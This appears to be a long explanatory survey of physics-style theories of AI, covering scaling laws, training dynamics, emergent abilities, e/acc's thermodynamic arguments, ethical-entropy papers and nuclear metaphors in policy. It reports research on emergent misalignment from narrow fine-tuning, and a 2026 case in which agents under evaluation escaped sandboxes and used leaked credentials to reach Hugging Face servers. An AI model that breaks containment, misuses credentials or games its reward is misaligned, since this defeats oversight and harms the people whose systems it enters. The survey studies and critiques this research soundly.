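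Kaplan and colleagues compared these relations to the ideal gas law, which connects a gas's pressure, volume and temperature whatever the gas is made of. The loss likewise depended little on a model's shape. A wide 6-layer model came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. But unlike Boltzmann's constant, which is the same for every gas, N_c depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Physicists can also derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, while Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for their laws.

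"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) calculates that its laws must eventually fail, because two of its formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss cannot keep falling towards zero.

### Chinchilla's correction

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a laboratory with ten times the budget should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. One of their three methods was to fit the equation

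L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, and the other two terms are the costs of a limited model and limited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models, so the losses they recorded partway through were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues had also studied mostly smaller models.

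To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the fitted equation, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited data adds 0.25. For Chinchilla the figures are 0.08 and 0.16, a smaller total, so it should do better. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points ahead of Gopher. The largest model used to find the rule had 16 billion parameters, so the prediction was out-of-sample.

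*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other teams have also found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality data. Companies often ignore Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter because it minimises only the compute used for training, and a smaller model also needs less compute each time somebody uses it. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

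### Deriving an exponent from text

Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a "statistical mechanics" that would explain their scaling laws. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent of the scaling law for data from two properties of text. First, the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. Second, the next token becomes easier to predict with more context, and the uncertainty that further context could still remove falls as n^−γ, where n is now the number of preceding tokens already seen.

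1. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent links with a strength of about 1/√D.
2. A model can learn only from links stronger than that, and these reach back to a distance of about n = D^(1/2β).
3. If the model uses everything within that distance well, its excess loss is about n^−γ, or D^(−γ/2β).

If β is 1 and γ is 0.3, four times as much text halves the noise and doubles the usable distance, so the excess loss falls by 19 percent. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the results for small models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles.

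This is a much better explanation than a fitted curve, because the exponent could have come out wrong. But it still depends partly on training. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible passages to count directly. They expect the third step to fail for simpler models, such as shallow networks.

Scaling laws can appear without power laws in the training data's correlations, so power laws in language may not be their cause. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found scaling laws in models trained to predict random walks that had no such power laws. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (October 2026), Enoch and Dohmatob derived an exact law for a toy model of word pairs, but still described first-principles explanations as limited "even in simple settings".

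### From loss to particular tasks

Loss is a less reliable guide to what users care about, such as whether a model can answer questions or write programs. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance got worse, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. When the researchers compared two collections of training text, which one seemed better for a question-answering task depended on the text they used to measure the loss.

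According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a model's loss corresponds closely to its ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. A company that scales up its existing training recipe can therefore trust its forecasts of ability more than one that also switches to new data.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls a scaling law "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem. By that description, scaling laws are the same kind of law as Weber's law for noticeable differences. They describe a model's loss, so forecasting its capabilities requires separate evidence.

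### A conserved quantity in training

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In an idealised, continuous version the steps are infinitely small. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so that its output is abx. If the correct output is y and the loss is ½(abx − y)², then

da/dt = −(abx − y)bx

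db/dt = −(abx − y)ax.

It follows that

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt) = −2(abx − y)abx + 2(abx − y)abx = 0.

So a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Suppose x is 1, y is 35, and training starts with a = 5 and b = 1, so a² − b² is 24. Many pairs of numbers multiply to 35, but training has to end at a = 7 and b = 5, because 49 − 25 is also 24 and no other positive pair satisfies both conditions.

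The reason is a symmetry. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The loss is flat in that direction, so the steepest path downhill runs at right angles to it, and a² − b² stays constant along that path. Noether's theorem does not apply directly, because a network trained in this way has no inertia and does not obey a principle of least action. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved a similar theorem for gradient descent. For a common type of neuron, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of its incoming parameters minus the same sum for its outgoing ones.

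Their theorem requires a condition besides the symmetry, so some symmetries yield no conservation law in frameworks of this kind, as *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) points out. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) connects the results to Noether's original theorem by treating training as motion with very strong friction.

Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation law. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step in the example moves a to 5.3 and b to 2.5, and a² − b² drops from 24 to 21.84. With a rate of 0.001, a² − b² drops only to 23.98. Weight decay, a common technique that continually shrinks all the parameters, also breaks the law. If it adds −λa to the first equation and −λb to the second, a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt).

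Kunin and colleagues worked out how the formerly conserved quantities change under both effects, and their formulas matched the training of a full-sized image classifier. The broken law is useful because researchers can calculate where the missing amount went, as they can with the energy of a ball falling through air. But neither the exact law nor the broken one implies that a network's knowledge or ability is conserved.

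### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the name "emergent abilities" for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. Some abilities seemed to appear quite suddenly, and people compared them to phase transitions. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit number and gets no credit unless every digit is right:

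| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is correct, steady improvement on single digits looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. Most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous scores instead, although they allowed that some jumps might be real, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes. Their objection only removes a reason for thinking that something abrupt happened inside the model. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number still has good reason to care about whether the whole answer is right.

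Some jumps remain when models are scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and found that performance on two exam-style tests began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point. That shows a threshold, but performance could still improve gradually after the loss crosses it.

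*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) has stronger evidence of an abrupt difference. It compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the models fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The clusters remained when a continuous score replaced the all-or-nothing one. If larger models are just more likely to land in the successful cluster, a sudden jump in performance between two sizes may partly reflect luck, and researchers should train several models of each size before reporting such a jump.

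### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A measured order parameter would make talk of phase transitions more precise. One candidate comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and described it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

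To see when this happens, they trained a smaller open model on insecure code and a comparison model on secure code, testing both every 10 training steps. The two began to diverge after about 40 steps. From then on, the insecure-code model gave misaligned choices a steadily rising log-probability, which looks more like a gradual drift than a phase transition.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a more abrupt change in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In one run, its alignment score stayed close to that of a comparison model until step 8 of 40, then fell sharply. By step 8 it had learned 93 percent of the coding task. But only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both repetitions of the experiment, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Stopping training early prevented misalignment in 5 of 7 affected runs while keeping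 at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough, so whether it works may depend on the model.

Researchers have also looked for a transition by varying the share of bad examples in the training data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* and reported a turning point when about half of the examples were wrong. Their evidence is weak, because the paper describes the effect of 10 to 25 percent wrong data as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead measured an internal signal associated with a "toxic persona", which began to rise with as little as 5 percent incorrect data and changed smoothly. As with emergent abilities, the apparent threshold may depend on what the researchers measure.

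In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a proposed internal sign of the transition, a sudden turn in the direction the parameters move during training. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. A turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misbehaviour and did not recur in the later phases. The model also seemed to recover quickly, after only 40 good examples, but this effect largely disappeared when the safe answers were not longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues did reproduce the misbehaviour itself.

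In the Ising model, a small grid of spins changes gradually as it cools, and the change becomes sharper as the grid grows. A good test for neural networks would be whether the shift in behaviour also becomes sharper in larger models when the data and the continuous measure stay the same.

### Sampling temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score, z. The token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature, which a user can often set. This is the formula for the probability of an arrangement of spins, with −z in place of the energy and T in place of kT. If one token is 4 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 16 times as likely at T = 0.5 and twice as likely at T = 2.

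Those predictions are exact because programmers built the formula into the software. The temperature setting is unrelated to the computer's physical temperature. Lowering it makes answers more repetitive, but makes them more accurate only if the model's most probable tokens are the right ones.

### Free energy in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses free energy to study which solutions a statistical model prefers. Its free energy is

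F = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where n is the number of training examples, L(w) is the average loss with parameters w, and φ(w) describes how plausible those parameters were beforehand. This equals the total surprise of the training data, the quantity that variational free energy bounds from above. Watanabe proved that, for large n and apart from smaller terms,

F ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n.

L₀ is the lowest possible loss. The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the range of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed loss approaches L₀. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. The network with output abx has two parameters, a and b, but its λ is 1/2 instead of 1 if the correct value of ab is zero, because a can then take any value when b is zero, and b can take any value when a is zero.

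The theory predicts that a learner that follows Bayes's rule will prefer simple solutions at first and may later switch abruptly to a complex one. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.48 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy. The complex one overtakes it at about 3,200 examples, when its advantage in loss, 0.02n, exceeds its extra penalty, 8 ln n.

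Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes's rule, so this theorem does not guarantee that networks will switch in the same way during training. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ while training small language models and used it to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes in what the models had learned. For example, the models learned common pairs of words before longer phrases. This supports λ as a useful measurement, but it does not show that free energy drives the changes.

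### The neural thermodynamic laws

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, picture the loss as a landscape in which a river flows slowly downhill through a steep valley. Training makes lasting progress along the river, while random variation between batches of data makes the parameters bounce between the valley's sides. In their simplest model, the bouncing adds an average loss of

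ησ²/4,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the noise. The steepness of the valley cancels out. They compare this to the equipartition theorem in physics, by which a vibrating particle's average energy depends on its temperature and not on the stiffness of its spring. The learning rate thus takes the place of temperature.

The theory predicts that the final loss should rise in a straight line with the final learning rate. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the line was

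loss = 3.145 + 110η.

Halving the final learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 therefore lowers the loss from about 3.21 to 3.18. According to the theory, the best schedule in the simplified landscape is to halve the learning rate at once and then lower it roughly in proportion to 1/t. Simulations of that landscape confirmed this.

Some of the other "laws" add less. The counterpart of the first law of thermodynamics only splits the loss into a river part and a valley part, and the formula for the bouncing also follows from ordinary statistics, without thermodynamics. The straight line fails at very low learning rates, where the final loss of GPT-2 rises again. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that, unlike a real temperature, the learning rate also sets how fast the parameters move, so if it falls too quickly, the bouncing has no time to die down.

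## 2022–2026: Thermodynamics as an argument for acceleration and a measure of alignment

The neural thermodynamic laws concern a learning rate and a loss, and anyone who can train a small language model can check them. Since 2022, other writers have drawn much larger conclusions from thermodynamics. Some argue that physics gives people a reason to build AI faster, and others argue that an AI system's values decay according to a law of their own.

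### The physics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Forbes later identified one of its founders, who wrote as Beff Jezos, as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 post, sets out the movement's argument from physics. It cites the physicist Jeremy England and concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Free energy here is the thermodynamic quantity, measured in joules, not Friston's variational free energy. According to the post, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of capturing more of it, and e/acc follows the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process.

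The same idea appears in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), a paper about AI's burden on the biosphere. It calls the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and concludes that nobody should halt that growth.

### England's formula

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a large collection of particles that can end up in either of two states, A or B. Their formula compares the chances:

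ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. R is the probability of returning to the start in the same time if everything ran backwards, and it is high when only low barriers separate the start from the outcome. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between routes. The word "exponentially" comes from the effect of heat on likelihood. If everything else is equal, an outcome that reliably gives off 3 kT more heat as it forms is e³ (about 20) times as likely.

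The paper illustrates the mechanism with a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row, with equally high walls on either side. An outside force rapidly raises and lowers the left hollow and its wall together, so climbing back out of the hollow is always equally hard. Most jumps to the left happen when the left wall is low. The left hollow is then low too, so the jump gives off heat, while a jump to the right gives off none. If the walls average 10 kT in height, the particle jumps left about 27 times as often as right.

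The formula applies to matter that touches surroundings at a fixed temperature while an outside influence, such as light or shaking, does work on it. Perunov and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that it would be useful. Calculating R requires the rate of every possible transition, and someone who knows those rates "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They instead used the formula to argue for a general tendency. They also warned that the outcome with the most heat need not be a likely one, because a large Φ can cancel a large Ψ.

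The *Notes* also stretch the result in a more important way. Ψ measures the heat given off while a state forms, but e/acc makes a claim about how much energy a civilisation will capture afterwards. A state that gave off a lot of heat while forming won't necessarily capture a lot of energy later. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, a friendly introduction to the theory, calls it "still somewhat controversial" and describes a simulation of simple chemistry by England and two colleagues in which the final states absorbed work less well than the states before them. Marsh also reports a referee's objection that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point.

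### A tree, the Earth and Mercury

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but asks whether it helps predict where life will appear. Suppose only light and heat can pass in or out of a region containing a tree and its soil. The leaves turn some sunlight into sugar, which the tree later burns, and nearly all the energy ends up as heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight warms the soil directly and still ends up as heat, so the Ψ term hardly favours the tree. The tree makes some difference, because dark leaves absorb more light than pale sand, but predicting from that difference requires facts about the leaves and sand that the formula doesn't supply.

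The same holds for the whole Earth, which takes in sunlight and radiates about as much energy into space, whether or not anything living uses it in between. Mercury has no life, yet it intercepts between 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight as the Earth, because it receives 4.6 to 10.6 times as much per square metre on a disc with about 14 percent of the area. The amount of energy a planet dissipates is therefore a very poor guide to whether anything lives there. This does not refute England's formula, which compares two outcomes for the same matter under the same influence. Whether a planet has life depends on the chemistry, which the formula includes in Ω and R, the terms nobody can calculate for a planet.

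The *Notes* apply the result to the universe as a whole, where it fails for a simpler reason. The formula assumes that something outside the system does work on it, and nobody knows of anything outside the universe that does.

Maximising entropy is also a strange goal, because a civilisation that pursued it would do best to throw itself into a black hole. Burning a kilogram of petrol near room temperature creates about 150,000 joules per kelvin of entropy. Dropping the same kilogram into a black hole with the mass of the Sun creates about 10²⁴ joules per kelvin, ten billion billion times as much.

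### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if physics favoured civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that people should help bring them about. The LessWrong critique points out that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to fall. If the tendency towards growth were that strong, there would be no point in e/acc urging people to follow it. If people can resist it, they need a reason not to, and the existence of the tendency isn't one. For most of history a large share of children died of natural causes, and few people think medicine was wrong to interfere. A reader made the same point in a comment under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who won't treat a cancer because the patient's nutrients ought to return to the soil.

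Other writers have used the same physics to support nearly opposite advice. In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald told people to waste no energy, because the second law makes useful energy scarce. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes the information ethics of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose first rule is that nobody ought to cause entropy in the world of information, for instance by sending spam. Thermodynamics is equally compatible with all three positions, so their values must come from somewhere else.

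The *Notes* do contain such a value, that life and intelligence are worth preserving and spreading, and many people share it. Physics can then help identify the means, for example by showing that most free energy lies beyond the Earth. But e/acc and its opponents disagree about whether fast AI development preserves life or endangers it, and England's formula is irrelevant to that question.

### The movement's better argument

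The case in the *Notes* against central control is stronger, and it doesn't depend on England. Regulators work with simplified models of a complicated economy. Information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and a mistake at the top affects everybody. Competing companies can try many uses of a new technology at once and copy whatever works. Economists, notably Friedrich Hayek, had already made a large part of this argument by the 1940s without using thermodynamics.

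The *Notes* support it with the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of a population leaves 1 copy each and the other half leaves 1.2. The average is 1.1, and in the next generation it rises to about 1.109 because the second type now makes up 55 percent of the population. If everyone had left 1.1 copies, the average would have stayed the same.

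But fitness here means the number of copies, and a product can spread quickly without being good for anyone. The argument also depends on failures being local and on somebody surviving to learn from them. Both are true of most new products, so it is a good argument against regulating most software. It is weakest for mistakes that nobody can undo, which are mostly what people fear from advanced AI when they worry about it.

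### Ethical entropy

*The Second Law of Intelligence* (Fadli, 2025) applies thermodynamics to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Fadli proposes that a system's "ethical entropy", S, rises unless people continually do "alignment work". S is Shannon's entropy formula applied to the probabilities that the system pursues each of several goals. It changes at the rate σ − γ, where σ comes from random noise and badly specified rewards in training, and γ is the alignment work. Fadli argues that far more settings of a model's parameters produce misaligned behaviour than aligned behaviour, so noise should move the model towards misalignment.

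A gas spreads through a box because nothing favours one arrangement over another. In training, however, the loss or reward pulls the parameters in particular directions, and this can make a model more consistent at the wrong thing. Suppose a badly chosen reward raises the chance that a model flatters its user from 50 to 99 percent. The model is much worse, but its entropy over the two goals, flattery and honesty, has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. Yet Fadli counts this kind of reward gaming as a source of rising entropy. Fadli does say that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the remaining goal is the intended one, but the formula does not measure whether it is.

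To validate the law, Fadli simulated a model with 7 billion parameters by solving the equation for S numerically, without training a model. Entropy rose without alignment work and fell with it because the equation requires that. Without alignment work, S went from 0.32 nats to an average of 1.69. Fadli describes the starting value as 90 percent of the probability on the intended goal, and 0.32 nats fits a 90–10 split between two goals. But entropy can be at most 0.69 nats for two goals and 1.61 for five, limits that the equation does not include, so an entropy of 1.69 requires at least six goals.

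### Measuring ethical entropy in language models

A second paper, Fadli's *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025), starts from real replies and sorts them into five categories: proper help, misaligned help, proper refusal, improper refusal and irrelevant answers. Fadli trained a classifier on 1,500 replies labelled by three annotators. The classifier, based on Google's small language model T5, reached 94.2 percent accuracy. Fadli then collected 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, half from a test of truthfulness and half from a set of harmful requests, and calculated the entropy of the categories for each prompt.

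The average was 0.70 nats for less aligned models and 0.12 for models tuned to follow instructions. For Claude and Gemini, Fadli had no untuned version and used older products in their place. The drop is believable, since tuning makes models behave more consistently. But consistency is all that the number measures:

| Replies to one prompt | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All proper help | 0 |
| All misaligned help | 0 |
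| 90% proper help, 10% misaligned help | 0.33 |
| 10% proper help, 90% misaligned help | 0.33 |
| Half proper help, half proper refusal | 0.69 |
| Equal shares of all five categories | 1.61 |

A model that always misbehaves in the same way gets a perfect score. A model that sometimes helps with a borderline request and sometimes refuses scores about as badly as the less aligned models did, even if both responses are sensible.

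The claim about drift has a worse problem, because entropy could not have risen at the reported rate for the whole simulation. Fadli reports that the less aligned models gained 0.013 nats per step over 1,000 simulated steps. That would total 13 nats, eight times the maximum for five categories, and even a model that started at zero would reach the maximum after about 124 steps. In Fadli's own case study of a chatbot, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or 0.0007 per step. This is 18 times slower than the simulated rate and below 0.001, the rate under which Fadli counts a system as stable.

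Fadli defines alignment work as the less aligned model's drift minus the tuned model's, which gives 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step (for GPT-4, 0.013 − 0.001 = 0.012). The paper presents this as support for the second law of intelligence, but the result is positive whenever the tuned model drifts less, whatever the cause. The protocol also assumes that the less aligned models drift at a constant rate. Testing the law would require measuring the work separately, perhaps as hours of human feedback or joules used in training, and checking whether more work led to less drift.

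The classifier could still be useful. It mistook proper help for misaligned help, or the reverse, in fewer than 3 percent of cases. An auditor could use it to report the share of replies in each category and to check whether misaligned help becomes more common in long conversations. The auditor could also report entropy alongside those shares as a measure of consistency. But Fadli's proposed alarm would need changing. It uses 50 replies to each prompt and goes off if entropy changes by more than 0.001 nats. If all 50 replies are proper help in one test and 49 are in the next, entropy rises by about 0.1 nats, a hundred times the threshold.

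### Intelligence entropy in teams of agents

Liu (2026), in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, is more careful about the analogy. Dexing Liu, who works at a technology company in Shanghai, proposes that disorder in a team of AI agents grows as

S(t) = S₀e^(αt),

and calls this an "Engineering Principle, not a Physical Law". Liu also admits that the main index used to estimate S depends on subjective weights.

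The formula's main prediction is the exponential curve, but the evidence for it is thin. Over 33.6 days of continuous running, a system's response time rose from 12.9 to 186.8 seconds. Two measurements can't show that the growth was exponential. A measurement halfway through would have been much more informative, since an exponential would have given about 49 seconds and a straight line about 100. The system's database also grew from about 10 to 762 megabytes and shrank again after a cleanup, and an overfull database is a more ordinary explanation for slow responses.

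Liu reports that a protocol in which agents confirm each message cut message loss from 69–98 percent to about zero. This result is measurable, and useful if it holds up, but engineers have used delivery confirmations for decades without a theory of entropy. The paper also claims about 100,000 completed experiments, but its table of stages lists 3,300 completed runs, another 10,000 in progress and a 100,000-run experiment still to come.

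### Chatbots and home-made physics

Chatbots make it easy to produce a theory in the style of physics, but there is little direct evidence of how often people use them this way. LessWrong's editors evidently see it as a problem. In May they rejected a post by Meewisse (2026), which proposed that intelligence is the management of two streams of entropy, one from the senses and one from the brain's own modelling. Their notice on the post includes a checklist for new authors that rules out ideas generated through extensive chats with language models and posts that offer "novel interpretations of physics". The notice doesn't establish that a chatbot helped with Meewisse's post, or how common such posts are.

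### Theories that start from joules

Other recent work starts from measurable energy. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), a blog post, uses thermodynamics for the opposite purpose to e/acc. It compares some claims about superintelligence to perpetual motion machines and looks for a law that would rule out those claims, as the second law of thermodynamics rules out the machines. One inspiration is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, but the limit rules out very little by itself. At room temperature, a machine that uses 20 watts, as a brain does, could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second without violating it.

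Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures in bits per joule, one for how much an agent learns about a specified part of its environment and one for how much influence it has over what it will sense next. They call the results "benchmark-relative rather than universal". They also derive a minimum energy for learning, on the scale of Landauer's limit, which holds only if the calculation includes everything inside a closed boundary. A robot that receives a memory card somebody else has filled gains information while using little energy itself, because the heat was given off elsewhere. An experiment that seemed to use less energy than the minimum would therefore most likely have left something out of the calculation.

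Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system achieves for each nat of information it irreversibly processes. Someone has to choose the goal, so physics alone cannot determine which of two systems is more intelligent. Fagan extends the theory to quantum measurement and, as a hypothesis, to gravity, where it yields known equations. This agreement is reassuring but does not test the definition of intelligence.

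In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026), "energy" is a budget inside a computer program. Small programs compete for it and dissolve when they run out. Like sampling temperature, it is a number that programmers control, which is fine for a simulation. Zare predicts that specialisation and reasoning by analogy will emerge without anyone rewarding them, and researchers can check this by running the program. Zare also claims that such a system cannot game human intentions because it has no reward. This is doubtful, because people also write the rule for allocating energy, and programs can exploit its gaps.

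Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, raises an objection that also applies to e/acc: flames and hurricanes maintain order by dissipating energy, but they are not intelligent. Djordjevic therefore counts only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to it, and divides the amount gained by the energy dissipated in learning it. In a small worked example, three learners each see two bits per round for eight rounds, and only the first bit determines the right action.

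| Learner | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy (units of kT ln 2) | Useful bits per unit | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| Memorises every case | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 54% |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The first two learners do equally well in training, and the difference between them appears only in new settings. The energy figures are assumptions based on erasing two or three bits per round at Landauer's limit. Real chips use vastly more energy.

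Djordjevic also predicts that, among systems trained on the same hardware and the same family of tasks, useful information should predict how well they adapt to new tasks better than their size or energy use does. If size predicts this better, that would count against the theory. Size will be hard to beat because it already predicts a language model's loss very well and parameters are easy to count, whereas Djordjevic admits that no general method yet exists for estimating useful information in a large model.

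## 2023–2026: Nuclear comparisons in AI policy and experiments on persuasive terminology

Legislators who worry about dangerous AI models have no general way to measure danger, a problem similar to Djordjevic's difficulty with measuring useful information. Several governments have therefore tied legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. Supporters often compare these rules with the control of uranium. Policy writers have also borrowed "critical mass", "chain reaction" and "containment" from nuclear physics and engineering, and "momentum" and "friction" from mechanics.

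### Critical mass, friction and containment

Uranium has a critical mass because fission releases neutrons throughout its volume, but they escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by 8 and its surface area by 4, so a larger share of the neutrons stays inside and causes further fissions. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction if it weighs at least about 50 kilograms.

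Policy writers who call for a "critical mass" of safety researchers, or of countries signing a treaty, usually mean "enough". Used as in physics, the term would also mean that the effort dies out below some number and grows by itself above it. Supporting that claim would require a count comparable to counting neutrons, such as how many further countries join because one has joined. Calling something a "chain reaction" requires the same count, which Yudkowsky's model of AI progress also lacks.

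The term "momentum" can be more misleading. A moving body keeps its momentum until an outside force acts on it, so saying that a programme has momentum implies that it will continue unless somebody stops it. But a government safety institute closes when its funding runs out, even if nobody opposes it.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) recommends friction for high-risk actions. In policy, friction means any extra step that slows people down, a metaphor from mechanics, where friction opposes sliding and turns kinetic energy into heat. The extra step can be measured in hours or approvals, and a regulator can check whether a waiting period reduces misuse.

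Engineers design a nuclear reactor's containment building to hold a stated pressure, then test it for leaks. AI developers contain a system by cutting it off from other computers, and they can test that barrier too. In 2026 AI agents under evaluation got past such barriers, found leaked credentials and used them to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects that reports described this with metaphors such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". The objection is stronger against "rogue agency", because investigators can confirm from logs which computers an agent reached, but not that it has a will of its own.

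### What researchers take from nuclear history

Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", and most research on the comparison does the same. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. These works cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international agreements and domestic safety rules, and very little of their advice depends on how fission works.

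A typical comparison is with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. That could be good advice, but it doesn't depend on the weapon being nuclear and would apply equally to a poison gas. In another study, Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Ord therefore advises AI developers against relying on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end.

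Some proposals adapt nuclear strategy more closely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, replaces mutual assured destruction with "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state refrains from racing to build a superintelligent AI because rivals could sabotage the project. Deterrence requires each side to notice what the other is doing. This may be harder with AI than it was with missile silos, which satellites could photograph during the Cold War, because a training run for a dangerous model may look much like any other large computing job.

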